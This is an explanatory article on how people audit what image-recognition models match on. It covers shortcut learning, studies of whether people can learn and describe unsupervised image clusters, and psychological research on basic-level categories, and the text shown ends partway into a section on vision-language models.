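# Human auditing of learned visual categories: whether users can tell what a vision model matches on

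## What a vision model matches on, and what it takes to check it

In human auditing of learned visual categories, people inspect an image-recognition model to try to work out which property of the images it responds to. A vision model can sort photographs into groups without labels, respond strongly to some pictures and weakly to others, or score two pictures as a match, but its output doesn't include a reason. It may group photographs of dogs because of the dogs or because of the lawns behind them, and an auditor has only the pictures and the scores as evidence. Checking the auditor's answer is a separate problem, because a person can sort more pictures correctly and still be wrong about what the model matches on.

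### From an image to a similarity score

A vision model turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and groups or matches photographs by comparing these lists. DINOv3, which Meta published in 2025, is a current example. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that mix information across patches. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest version, which uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 4,096 numbers per patch. An additional list, the CLS token, belongs to no particular patch and serves as the embedding of the whole image. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a system that operates an electron microscope, uses a smaller version. It shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives a grid of 14 by 14 patches with 384 numbers each.

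Nobody decides what the individual numbers stand for. DINOv3 learned from images without human labels, and part of its training rewards matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Two crops of a dog on a lawn will often share parts of both, and nothing in that training marks the dog as more important than the lawn.

To compare two images, a program computes a *similarity score* from their embeddings. The usual choice is cosine similarity, which for embeddings a and b is

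cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Siméoni and colleagues use this score to rank a database of pictures and find other photographs of the same landmark or artwork. Clustering also depends on how close embeddings are to each other. The k-means algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each image to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. It does not name the resulting clusters. To assemble training data for DINOv3, its developers clustered about 17 billion Instagram images in five levels, from 200 million small clusters up to 25,000 large ones.

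A *feature* is a unit or direction inside the model that responds to some images more than others, and its *activation* measures how strongly it responds. For a direction w, the activation on an image with embedding a can be the dot product a · w. Some features come from single neurons, and others come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the model's activations using a few active features out of many.

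All of these operations compress a picture drastically. A similarity of 0.83 between two dog photographs could reflect the same breed, lawn or camera angle. *AutoRASOR* describes DINOv3's patch similarities as consistently in line with human visual judgement. That is useful for sorting micrographs, but a person and a model can draw the same boundary based on different visual features.

### Correlation and reliance

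A model *relies* on a property if changing that property alone changes its output. This is a stronger condition than correlation. If dogs in a collection usually stand on grass, a feature that responds only to dogs will still have high activations on grassy pictures.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put the condition into a formula. For a property C that an image either has or lacks, and a classifier f, the effect of C on the output is

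CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is the image, E is an average over images, and "do" means intervening to set the property while leaving everything else unchanged. Collecting images that already have the property does not count, because those images will differ from the rest in other ways too.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they flipped a bar's colour and kept its position and width, the network's output stayed the same, so the effect of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, an established method for scoring how much a human-named concept matters to a model, gave colour a score of 1.0. Colour in this dataset is a *spurious feature*, a property that predicts the label in the training data but does not define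 the category. Since the network did not use colour, finding a spurious feature in the data is a reason to suspect that a model relies on it, but not proof.

Altering photographs is harder than recolouring bars, so Goyal and colleagues used a generative model to make the altered versions. They warned that it could absorb the same correlations and draw cars when prompted for bicycles. Image generators have improved since. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose properties, generate or edit images to test them, and revise its proposal when the scores did not fit. This agent concluded that CLIP, a widely used model that relates images to text, relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The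 agent's final check compares generated images that have the property with generated images that lack it, so anything else the generator tends to draw along with a classroom can contribute to the difference.

### Shortcut learning

In machine learning, reliance on the wrong property is called shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Their examples include classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

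They also trained a small network on a toy task, separating stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it could have done so by judging shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. Testing it on more pictures like these could not have shown which rule it used. When the experimenters moved the objects, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network relied on location.

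Geirhos and colleagues attribute the surprise to observers' rarely stated assumption that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. They describe rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

Later evidence weakens that paper's claim that standard networks strongly rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape. The claim rested on images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such images show which cue determines the network's answer when the two conflict, and that a cue may do so because it is more conspicuous. The texture in these images also covered the background. The researchers instead weakened one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. An older type of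 network kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed but only 28% when the image was cut into a six-by-six grid and shuffled, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling. The comparison between the network's two results is a little uneven, since by the researchers' measurements the shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape information and the texture filter only about half of the texture. Still, a gap this large is hard to reconcile with a network that relies mainly on texture.

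### Nine dogs on grass

Suppose an auditor looks at nine reference images, the images that activate a feature most strongly, and all nine show a dog on grass. The feature may respond to dogs, to grass or to green. The auditor can't tell which from these images alone, because all nine contain all three.

A common test of whether the auditor has understood a feature is a *forced choice*, in which the auditor sees two new images and must say which one activates the feature more. The *chance level*, the success rate of pure guessing, is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Someone who guesses on 20 two-way questions will get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is decent evidence that the person knows something, though what it shows they know depends on which image pairs were used.

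| Pair of query images | If the feature responds to dogs | If it responds to grass | If it responds to green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass, or a bare yellow ear of corn | Dog on grass | Dog on grass | Dog on grass |
| Dog on sand, or sheep on green grass | Dog on sand | Sheep on grass | Sheep on grass |
| Straw-coloured dry lawn, or a green wall | Neither | Dry lawn | Green wall |

An auditor who holds any of the three beliefs answers the corn pair correctly, so even a perfect score on a hundred such pairs doesn't show which belief the auditor holds. The sheep pair distinguishes the dog belief from the other two. If the feature responds to grass, an auditor who thinks it responds to dogs gets every such pair wrong, despite a perfect score on the corn pairs. Distinguishing grass from green requires another pair, in which one image shows grass that isn't green and the other shows something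 green that isn't grass.

Burgert and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the pair with the sheep puts cues in conflict. A feature that requires both a dog and grass would respond weakly to both pictures, and one would still rank higher. The remedy is to read the activations as well as the ranking, and to edit one picture at a time, replacing the lawn with sand while keeping the same dog in the same pose. Combinations are difficult even for automated auditors. Li and colleagues built five detectors that required two properties at once and five that responded to either one. Their agent found both properties for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, apparently because it stopped searching once it had found one that worked.

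### Four abilities

An audit can test whether a person can *recognise* further members of a category, *name* it, *predict* how a change to an image will affect the model's output, or *judge* whether the matched property is relevant to the task. A person who succeeds at one of these may still fail at the next.

People can recognize a category by general resemblance without being able to put into words what its members share. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) reviews models that classify images by comparing patches with stored examples, called prototypes. It cites an experiment in which people had to find the odd one out among image segments, and between 97% and 99% of their answers were correct. When participants had to describe a set of segments in one word, 56% gave the most frequent word or a synonym of it. Nauta and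 Seifert suspect that the odd-one-out task was too easy, and suggest using intruders that somewhat resemble the category.

A name can fit every reference image and still give the wrong prediction. "Dogs on a lawn" accurately describes the nine pictures, but a user can't tell from it how the model will respond to a dog without a lawn. Li and colleagues' own agent first concluded that a teddy-bear detector favoured educational settings. Generated test images then showed that the detector scored highest when a child was handling the bear, whether or not the scene was educational. The agent had first named a setting that often appeared with high scores but wasn't needed for them.

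Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, introduced the usual names for two tests of prediction. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Asking which image will activate a feature is one example. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed this task by showing people an altered input and asking what the model would output. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found in synthetic studies that explanations that stay stable under small changes to the input worked best for counterfactual simulation, while short ones worked best for forward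 simulation under time pressure.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task, so an auditor can't settle it by studying the model alone. For example, an auditor may know how much a pedestrian detector's score drops when the crosswalk is removed, but whether that matters depends on where the car will drive and whether people there cross away from crosswalks. Li and colleagues therefore say that their agent only identifies dependencies and leaves practitioners to judge them. Human practice isn't always the right standard either. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine, one may want a model to improve on the rule humans use.

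### Plausible and faithful explanations

Auditors are often given a *heatmap*, a coloured overlay that marks the image regions an explanation method credits with the model's output. In the example above, a heatmap concentrated on the lawn would be evidence that the model is not matching on the dog. It would not show whether the model matches on grass or on the colour green, because both occupy the same pixels.

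The overlay may also be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies to vision models too. A heatmap that outlines the dog looks sensible to nearly everyone, but the feature it is meant to explain may respond to the lawn. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because someone who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need one.

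An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to how the model works. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

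A heatmap shows which regions of an image supposedly matter to a model, and one can test this on the model itself. Erasing the regions marked as important should change the output, while erasing the others should not. Nauta and Seifert list some problems with this test on images. An image with a region erased is unlike anything in the training data, and the shape of the hole can itself reveal the class. If a model relies on car tyres, masking one of four leaves three others, so the output may not change. Other checks rest on other assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because conclusions vary across tasks and models.

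Forward simulation partly avoids this problem, because the person's answer is checked against the model's actual output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used this method with 20 test trials per participant, and hid the model's classification so that participants couldn't read off the answer. A low score is still ambiguous, because the explanation may have misdescribed the model or the person may have misread a correct explanation.

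## Image clusters found without labels: whether people can learn and describe them

In forward simulation, a person tries to predict a model's output, and one of the simplest outputs is the cluster in which the model places an image. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested whether people could predict this for clusters that two models had formed without labels. Both models are now old, but the experiment is still worth knowing in detail because it used the same task to test whether people could recognise a cluster and whether they could describe it, and because one change to that task lowered people's scores from near perfect to not far above guessing.

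Both models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories, but without using those categories. SeLa assigns each image to one of 3,000 clusters as part of its training. MoCo only produces embeddings, so the researchers used k-means to group them into 3,000 clusters.

### Learning a cluster from ten examples

Earlier studies had asked people to look at a group of images and name it. Laina and colleagues thought this too subjective, and tested whether people could learn the group instead. In each trial, a participant saw ten reference images drawn at random from a cluster and then two query images, one from the same cluster and one from outside it. The participant had to pick the better fit. *Learnability*, which the researchers also call semantic coherence, is the share of correct picks:

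C(X_c) = E[z = h(X̂_c, x_z, x_{1−z})]

Here X_c is the cluster, X̂_c is the set of ten reference images, x_0 is the query from the cluster and x_1 is the query from outside it. A coin toss z, either 0 or 1, sets the order of the two queries, and h is the participant's guess at z. E is the average over trials, where a correct guess counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so random guessing gives 50%. Participants don't have to describe the theme in words.

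The researchers wanted to test tidy clusters as well as messy ones, and sorted them by *purity*, which measures how far a cluster's images share a single ImageNet label:

Π(X_c) = 1 − H(l(X_c)) / log K

H is the entropy of the labels in the cluster, a measure of how widely they are spread, and K is the number of possible labels, here 1,000. If every image has the same label, purity is 1. A cluster divided evenly among ten labels has a purity of 0.67. A cluster in the lowest purity band tested, 0.3 to 0.4, is as mixed as one divided evenly among roughly 60 to 125 labels. The researchers took ten clusters from each model in each of seven purity bands. Each cluster had 20 trials, and three participants answered each trial.

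They also varied the outsider. A random negative is any image from outside the cluster. A *hard negative* comes from the most similar other cluster, meaning the one whose average embedding lies closest:

c* = argmin over c′ ≠ c of |α(X_c) − α(X_c′)|, where α(X) = (1/|X|) Σ f(x)

f(x) is an image's embedding and α(X) the average embedding of a cluster. The percentages of correct picks were as follows.

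| Purity | SeLa, random | SeLa, hard | MoCo, random | MoCo, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.5 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

People scored 99.0% on 20 of ImageNet's own categories when the negatives were random. They did about as well on clusters of middling purity, even though the images in those clusters carry many different labels. One reason is that ImageNet lacks labels for some obvious themes. For example, the most common ImageNet label in SeLa's cluster of babies is "bassinet". People had real trouble only with clusters in the lowest purity band, many of which consisted of blurry or grainy pictures.

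With hard negatives, scores fell to between 55% and 75%. If participants either know the answer or guess, someone who scores 64% knows it on about 28% of trials. Participants also agreed less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.98 for the ImageNet categories and at least 0.86 for random negatives above the lowest purity band, but between 0.07 and 0.52 for hard negatives. This low agreement looks more like guessing than like a shared wrong rule, such as sorting dogs by breed when the model had sorted them by lawn. Participants who shared a wrong rule would have agreed with each other while getting many answers wrong.

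### Theme and boundary

Laina and colleagues caution that hard negatives alone are a poor guide to whether a cluster makes sense, so a score of 64% may understate how well participants understood the clusters. Both models had three times as many clusters as ImageNet has categories. They had probably split many categories across several clusters, so the nearest cluster often showed the same thing. For example, a participant could fail to tell two clusters of zebras apart while understanding that both show zebras.

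That defence works if the question is whether clusters have meaning. But an auditor usually wants to know why the model put two zebras in different clusters, so the comparison that matters is with the neighbouring cluster. The dog clusters show why this comparison is difficult. The researchers searched automatically generated descriptions of the clusters for "dog" together with "grass" or "sleeping", and found that both models tended to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings, activity, pose or viewpoint rather than by breed. Most people would by default name all these clusters "dog", which doesn't distinguish between them. A participant who has learned "dogs on grass" will always reject a teapot, but will have no basis for choosing when both queries show a dog on grass and the model has separated them by viewpoint.

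The two sets of scores support the conclusion that people pick up the broad theme of a cluster but often miss the boundary that the model draws around it. It is hard to say how often, for two reasons. First, participants saw examples from only one side of the boundary. SeLa had two snow leopard clusters, one of portraits and one of full-body views, and separate clusters for indoor and beach volleyball. These differences are easy to see with both sets side by side, but someone shown only ten leopard portraits has little reason to think that framing matters more than fur. The researchers left tests with more negative examples to later work, and people might well do better on them. Second, some boundaries may not reflect any real difference between the images, because k-means assigns every image to a cluster, including images that are almost equally close to two centres.

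Even a high score would not establish reliance, since all the queries were existing photographs rather than edited versions of one another.

### Replacing the examples with a description

To measure *describability*, Laina and colleagues kept the same pairs of query images and replaced the ten reference images with a short text D_c:

C(X_c, D_c) = E[z = h(D_c, x_z, x_{1−z})]

Because the score now depends on the description as well as the cluster, a low score could come from an incoherent cluster or from a bad description of a coherent one. Comparing the score with the cluster's learnability helps tell which. The researchers also limited each person to one question per cluster per day, so that nobody could learn the cluster from the questions.

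Manually written descriptions scored between 94% and 99% in every purity band except the lowest. In that band, they scored higher than example images for SeLa's clusters (84.2% against 71.8%) and lower for MoCo's (78.3% against 89.8%). Descriptions can work better than examples when the theme is something like "low quality photo", which is easy to state but easy to overlook in ten pictures of unrelated things. Names can also work less well than images for coherent categories. ImageNet's category names scored 95.6%, against 99.0% for its images. Some of the names tested are ambiguous, such as "admiral", which refers to a butterfly in ImageNet.

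The researchers then automated the writing. In *class-level captioning*, a program has to describe a whole collection rather than a single picture. Theirs first used an existing captioning model to write a caption for each image. It then turned every caption into an embedding and chose one caption to stand for the cluster:

D_c = argmin over s in S_c of [average d(s, s⁺) − average d(s, s⁻)]

S_c is the set of captions in the cluster, s⁺ is another caption from the same cluster, s⁻ is a caption from a different cluster, and d is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity. The program selects a caption that resembles the others in its own cluster and differs from those in other clusters. Without the subtracted term, a caption as vague as "organism" could be selected because it fits everything.

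Participants did nearly as well with these captions as with manual descriptions, within five percentage points in every band above the lowest. But the program failed on clusters whose images shared a visual property rather than an object. One cluster seemed to be about felt and another about black circles, and the program called them "tennis ball" and "cup of coffee".

A high describability score doesn't mean that a description distinguishes its cluster from all the others, though. The 3,000 SeLa clusters received only 2,136 different captions. Twenty-one clusters shared the caption "dogs playing in the grass", so a user who knows only the caption can't tell which of them a new photograph will join. In a separate check, the researchers used the automatic captions as image search queries and ran ten results for each through SeLa. An image found with a cluster's own caption received a higher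 probability of belonging to that cluster than an image found with another cluster's caption 91% of the time. But SeLa ranked the described cluster first out of 3,000 for only 7.9% of the images. For the clusters used in the human experiments, the figure was 12.6% with automatic captions and 18.4% with manual ones. Irrelevant search results account for part of the shortfall, and random assignment would succeed only 0.03% of the time. Still, as in the human scores, the descriptions convey a cluster's theme much better than its boundaries. The researchers report no separate describability score for hard negatives, which would have tested this directly on people.

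### Intruders, membership and names

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent user study. Its system, LCBM, is an image classifier that first detects a small number of concepts and then combines them to predict a class. LCBM is trained with class labels such as "cat" or "truck" but no concept labels, so an auditor has to work out afterwards what each concept means from example images, as with a cluster.

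The study had 72 participants, who each answered 18 questions, half about LCBM's concepts and half about those of an earlier system, BotCL. In the intruder-image task, they saw five images and had to find the one that did not belong to the concept. In the membership task, they saw four images of a concept and had to choose another that belonged with them. The wrong options came from the same system's other concepts. In the naming task, they labelled a set of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern". Choosing "none" in the first two tasks counted as an error.

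People did better with LCBM on all three tasks. Their accuracy was up to 25% higher at finding the intruder and up to 64% higher at choosing the further member. These are the largest gaps, so they don't show how well people did on a typical concept. For naming, the researchers turned participants' labels into embeddings and measured how similar they were to one another. Similarity was higher with LCBM by as much as 0.35.

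The tasks were easier than the hard-negative test in two ways. The images came from dictionaries showing the seven training pictures that most strongly activate each concept, whereas Laina and colleagues had drawn cluster members at random. The wrong options came from other concepts but were not chosen to be close to the right one. *Clustering Internet Memes Through Template Matching and Multi-Dimensional Similarity* (2025) used a similar design to evaluate meme clusters, in which 12 non-expert judges were shown four images from one cluster and an intruder chosen at random from another. Like a random negative, a random intruder tests whether the cluster has some visible theme.

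In an example question from De Santis and colleagues, a participant can identify the intruder either as the only bird or as the only animal with a black coat, according to the caption. Both reasons lead to the correct answer, as all three beliefs did in the example with the dog and the ear of corn.

The naming score has a related weakness, since it rewards agreement between participants rather than accuracy about the model. Some of LCBM's concepts concern backgrounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one concept groups animals and objects with dark backgrounds. In a worked example, the classifier uses this concept and one for facial features to label a picture as a cat. If every participant called the first concept "animals", their names would be perfectly similar but miss the background. Researchers who ask for free-text names of sparse features face the same problem.

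People also rarely agree when they choose categories for themselves. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), 20 participants organised the same set of images and drew maps of the concepts they saw in it. No concept appeared in all 20 maps, and about 60% appeared in only one. The most common were "male" and "female", in 15 and 14 maps. There is therefore no single human way of dividing up a collection to compare a model's clusters against. A learnability test at least has a definite answer, because it fixes the model's grouping and measures whether people can reproduce it.

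### Descriptions that fit the images but not the model

In a small study of domain experts at one company, *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) found that participants couldn't always say why images were clustered together but often tried to give the cluster a meaningful description anyway. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such descriptions are correct. They studied slice discovery algorithms, which cluster images on which a model makes many mistakes so that a person can work out where the model fails. For example, a developer who sees a cluster of missed stop signs in snow might conclude that the detector fails in snow and pay to collect more snowy photographs.

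In their experiment, 15 participants looked at 40 such clusters and described, for each one they saw, a group of images on which an object detector would do badly. The researchers then gathered new images that matched each description, up to 40 at a time, and measured the gap

Gap(f, Φ) = (accuracy of f on all images of the object) − (accuracy of f on the described group Φ)

A description counted as correct if the gap exceeded a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, for instance, the detector would have to be more than 20 percentage points worse on snowy stop signs than on stop signs in general. This tests the description on images that were not used to form it.

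Participants produced correct descriptions more often from these clusters than from random samples of the detector's errors. But descriptions that fitted more of the 20 images shown from a cluster were not significantly more likely to be correct. For example, 20 missed stop signs may all stand in snow even though the detector finds most other snowy signs, because the algorithm selected the images partly for being errors. Participants also often described the same cluster differently. The study had only 15 participants and concerned errors, a narrower target than cluster membership. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a coherent cluster and a well-fitting description as knowledge of the model.

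### Newer models

SeLa and MoCo date from before the vision transformers now in common use, and their clusters may have been unusually hard to read. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, compared many models, including DINO, the forerunner of DINOv3. They replaced the participants with a simple predictor. An ordinary probe tries to predict a label from a model's embedding. Their reverse probe starts from more than 2,000 labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic style, most of them supplied by other classifiers, and predicts the cluster. The score estimates the mutual information between the two:

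I(f_K(x), y(x)) = H(f_K(x)) − H(f_K(x) | y(x))

f_K(x) is the cluster of image x and y(x) its list of labels. The first term is the uncertainty about the cluster before one sees the labels, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The direction matters for combinations. A model might group red apples together without representing redness anywhere else, and a reverse probe can give it credit for that.

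With 1,000 clusters per model, the probe predicted the right cluster for 34% of images with the first version of MoCo, 55% with DINO on the same older type of network, and 73% with DINO on a vision transformer. Newer models' clusters follow human-nameable properties more closely. Surroundings also seem to affect newer models' clusters less, at least among versions of MoCo. Adding scene labels to ImageNet's categories raised the normalised score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 2.9 points for the first version of MoCo and by only 0.3 for the third.

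The probe could also find differences between neighbouring clusters. Two MoCo clusters both contained only French horns, and ImageNet's labels could not separate them. Adding a label for people separated them, because the clusters differed in whether someone was playing the instrument. Other pairs differed in whether birds were flying or perched, or in where wolves were standing. Some of the boundaries that participants could not work out in 2020 may therefore have had names that a search through thousands of labels could have found. But the probe can't show whether a person would have thought of those names, and it can't distinguish features the model relies on from features that only correlate with its clusters.

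There appears to be no published repeat of the human hard-negative test on clusters from DINO or its successors. Recent work on wildlife photographs suggests that such a test would not be trivial. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) reports 224 to 278 clusters of birds and 211 to 270 of mammals from vision-transformer embeddings, with most species split into several clusters. The clusters that the researchers inspected almost always contained a single species. Splits within a species sometimes followed pose, such as animals lying down, or separated colour photographs from infrared and white-flash ones, and some clusters had snow in every image. An ecologist could find a split by age or sex useful, but would probably not want one by camera flash. The researchers identified these properties by looking at the clusters, so it is still a hypothesis that the model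 groups images by them.

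## Learned categories and the human basic level

Most people who see a photograph of a beagle call it a "dog" rather than an "animal" or a "beagle". Psychologists call this default the *basic level*. An auditor will tend to give a model's category a basic-level name first, and that name will mislead if the model has divided the images more finely or by different criteria, as it had with Laina and colleagues' dog clusters. Many newer models also answer in words and use the same everyday names as people, which can lead auditors to assume that the models group images as people do.

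### Why people say "dog"

The idea of a basic level goes back to *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), which argued that certain properties tend to occur together. A creature with feathers, for example, is much more likely to have wings than one with fur. Members of a broad category such as furniture have little in common, while a kitchen chair shares almost all its properties with other chairs. The basic level is the most inclusive level at which members still have a lot in common.

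To find the basic level, the researchers asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 named things, arranged in nine hierarchies of three levels each. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. "Furniture" had three attributes, "table", "lamp" and "chair" had nine on average, and narrower names such as "kitchen chair" had 10.3. The averages for tools were similar, at 3, 8.3 and 9.7. In both hierarchies, most of the attributes were added between the broadest level and the middle one. Among living things, "fish", "bird" and "tree" already had many attributes and turned out to be the students' basic categories. The researchers had expected the basic categories to be narrower ones, such as "trout" and "sparrow".

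Rosch and colleagues also tested whether objects in the same basic category have similar shapes. They traced outlines from photographs, scaled them to the same area and measured how much they overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, outlines from one basic category overlapped more than outlines from different basic categories under the same broad heading. They then drew the average of two outlines and asked students what it showed. Students named the object correctly 78% of the time when both outlines came from the same basic category. When the outlines came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a bed, students recognised the broad category, furniture, no better than chance unless they could still make out one of the original objects.

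In a timed test, students heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. They confirmed correct basic-level names fastest, in 535 milliseconds on average, compared with 591 for broader names and 659 for narrower ones. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognise an object as a member of its basic category and need further processing to place it in a broader or narrower one.

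They also tested children's ability to recognise a category separately from their ability to name it. Three-year-olds saw three pictures and had to choose the two that were the same kind of thing. They were right 99% of the time when the matching pictures showed the same basic category, such as two cats, and 55% of the time when the match was two different animals and the third picture was a vehicle. They named the basic-level pairs correctly only 65% of the time.

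### How expertise changes the default name

Rosch and colleagues suspected that the basic level depends partly on what a person knows. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested this in *Object Categories and Expertise* with dog experts and bird experts who had at least ten years' experience. Each experiment included 12 of each, and each group served as novices in the other's field.

In their own field, the experts listed almost as many new features for "robin" or "beagle" as for "bird" or "dog", but outside it they added far fewer at the narrower level. When asked to name pictures quickly, they used the narrower name on 57% of trials in their own field and 21% outside it. Bird experts did so for 74% of bird pictures, but dog experts for only 40% of dog pictures. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the two groups differ because bird-watchers practise telling species apart, while dog experts mostly train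 or breed one or two breeds.

Bird experts confirmed names like "robin" in 635 milliseconds, about as fast as they confirmed "bird" (616 milliseconds). Dog experts looking at the same birds took 824 milliseconds for names like "robin" and 737 for "bird". These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people always identify an object at the basic level first.

Tanaka and Taylor preferred to say that narrower categories had become easier for experts to access, rather than that the experts' basic level had moved down, because "dog" remains the most inclusive level at which the animals have similar shapes for any viewer. *The Expertise of Perception* (Tanaka and Philibert, 2022) does describe a downward shift, but in the level at which experts recognise objects. The disagreement is partly about whether "basic" refers to structure in the objects or to habits in the viewer. The viewer's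 habits matter a good deal for an audit, because a bird-watcher is more likely than a novice to notice that a model has put robins and sparrows in separate clusters. A study that recruits only novices may therefore underestimate what a specialist could find.

### Category utility

In *Explaining Basic Categories*, Corter and Gluck (1992) proposed a measure of how useful a category is, based on the idea that a useful category helps a person guess the features of its members.

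Suppose half of all animals in a collection have fur, and someone has to guess whether an unseen animal does. Corter and Gluck assume that people match their guesses to the frequencies, so this person guesses "fur" half the time. The guess has nothing to do with the particular animal, so the person correctly guesses fur on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of occasions. In general, this probability is P(f)² for a feature f. After learning that the animal belongs to category c, the person guesses from the frequencies within c, and the probability becomes P(f|c)². The category's utility is the gain, added up over all features and multiplied by how often the category occurs:

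CU(c) = P(c) Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

Take a collection of two beagles, two poodles, two salmon and two trout, and six features: moves, fur, barks, fins, lives in water and curly coat. Every animal moves, half of them have each of the next four features, and only the poodles have curly coats. For "dog", the features contribute as follows:

- moves: 1² − 1² = 0
- fur and barks: 1² − 0.5² = 0.75 each
- fins and lives in water: 0² − 0.5² = −0.25 each
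- curly coat: 0.5² − 0.25² = 0.1875

The sum is 1.1875. Half of the animals are dogs, so the utility is 0.59.

| Category | P(c) | Sum over features | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 1.1875 | 0.59 |
| Fish | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 0.47 |
| Poodle | 0.25 | 1.9375 | 0.48 |
| Beagle | 0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.23 |
| Salmon, and likewise trout | 0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.23 |

"Animal" scores 0 because it applies to everything in the collection, so it doesn't help with guessing. The guesser learns more from "poodle" than from "dog", but "poodle" applies half as often.

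Simpler measures tend to favour one end of the hierarchy. The probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a feature, P(c|f), never favours the narrower category, because every winged bird is also a winged animal. The reverse probability, P(f|c), generally favours the most specific category, because its members vary least. Category utility can be highest at a level in between, and Corter and Gluck report that it predicted the basic level both in natural hierarchies and in artificial ones that people learned in experiments.

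The result depends on the list of features, though. Suppose a dog expert knows one more feature that only poodles have in this collection, such as a coat that hardly sheds. Adding it raises "dog" to 0.69 and "poodle" to 0.72, so "poodle" overtakes "dog". This resembles the change Tanaka and Taylor found in experts.

A vision model's features may differ even more from a novice's. A photograph does not show barking, and without that feature, the original six give "poodle" a utility of 0.30 and "dog" only 0.22. Or suppose each of the four kinds of animal is photographed once on a lawn and once elsewhere, and two features are added to the original six: a green background and the texture of grass. "Photographed on a lawn" now has a utility of 0.75, while "dog" stays at 0.59. A model that groups these pictures by lawn has found a useful category, but its usefulness depends on features that a person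 asked about animals would not have listed.

### Everyday names from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and answers in text. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether two such models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, prefer basic-level names. They used ecoset, a collection of about 1.5 million images in 565 categories chosen because they are concrete and frequently named. They drew 50 images per category, 28,250 in all, and asked each model to describe the main subject in minimal words. They counted an answer as basic-level if it contained the category's name, as 60% of Llama's answers and 52% of Molmo's did.

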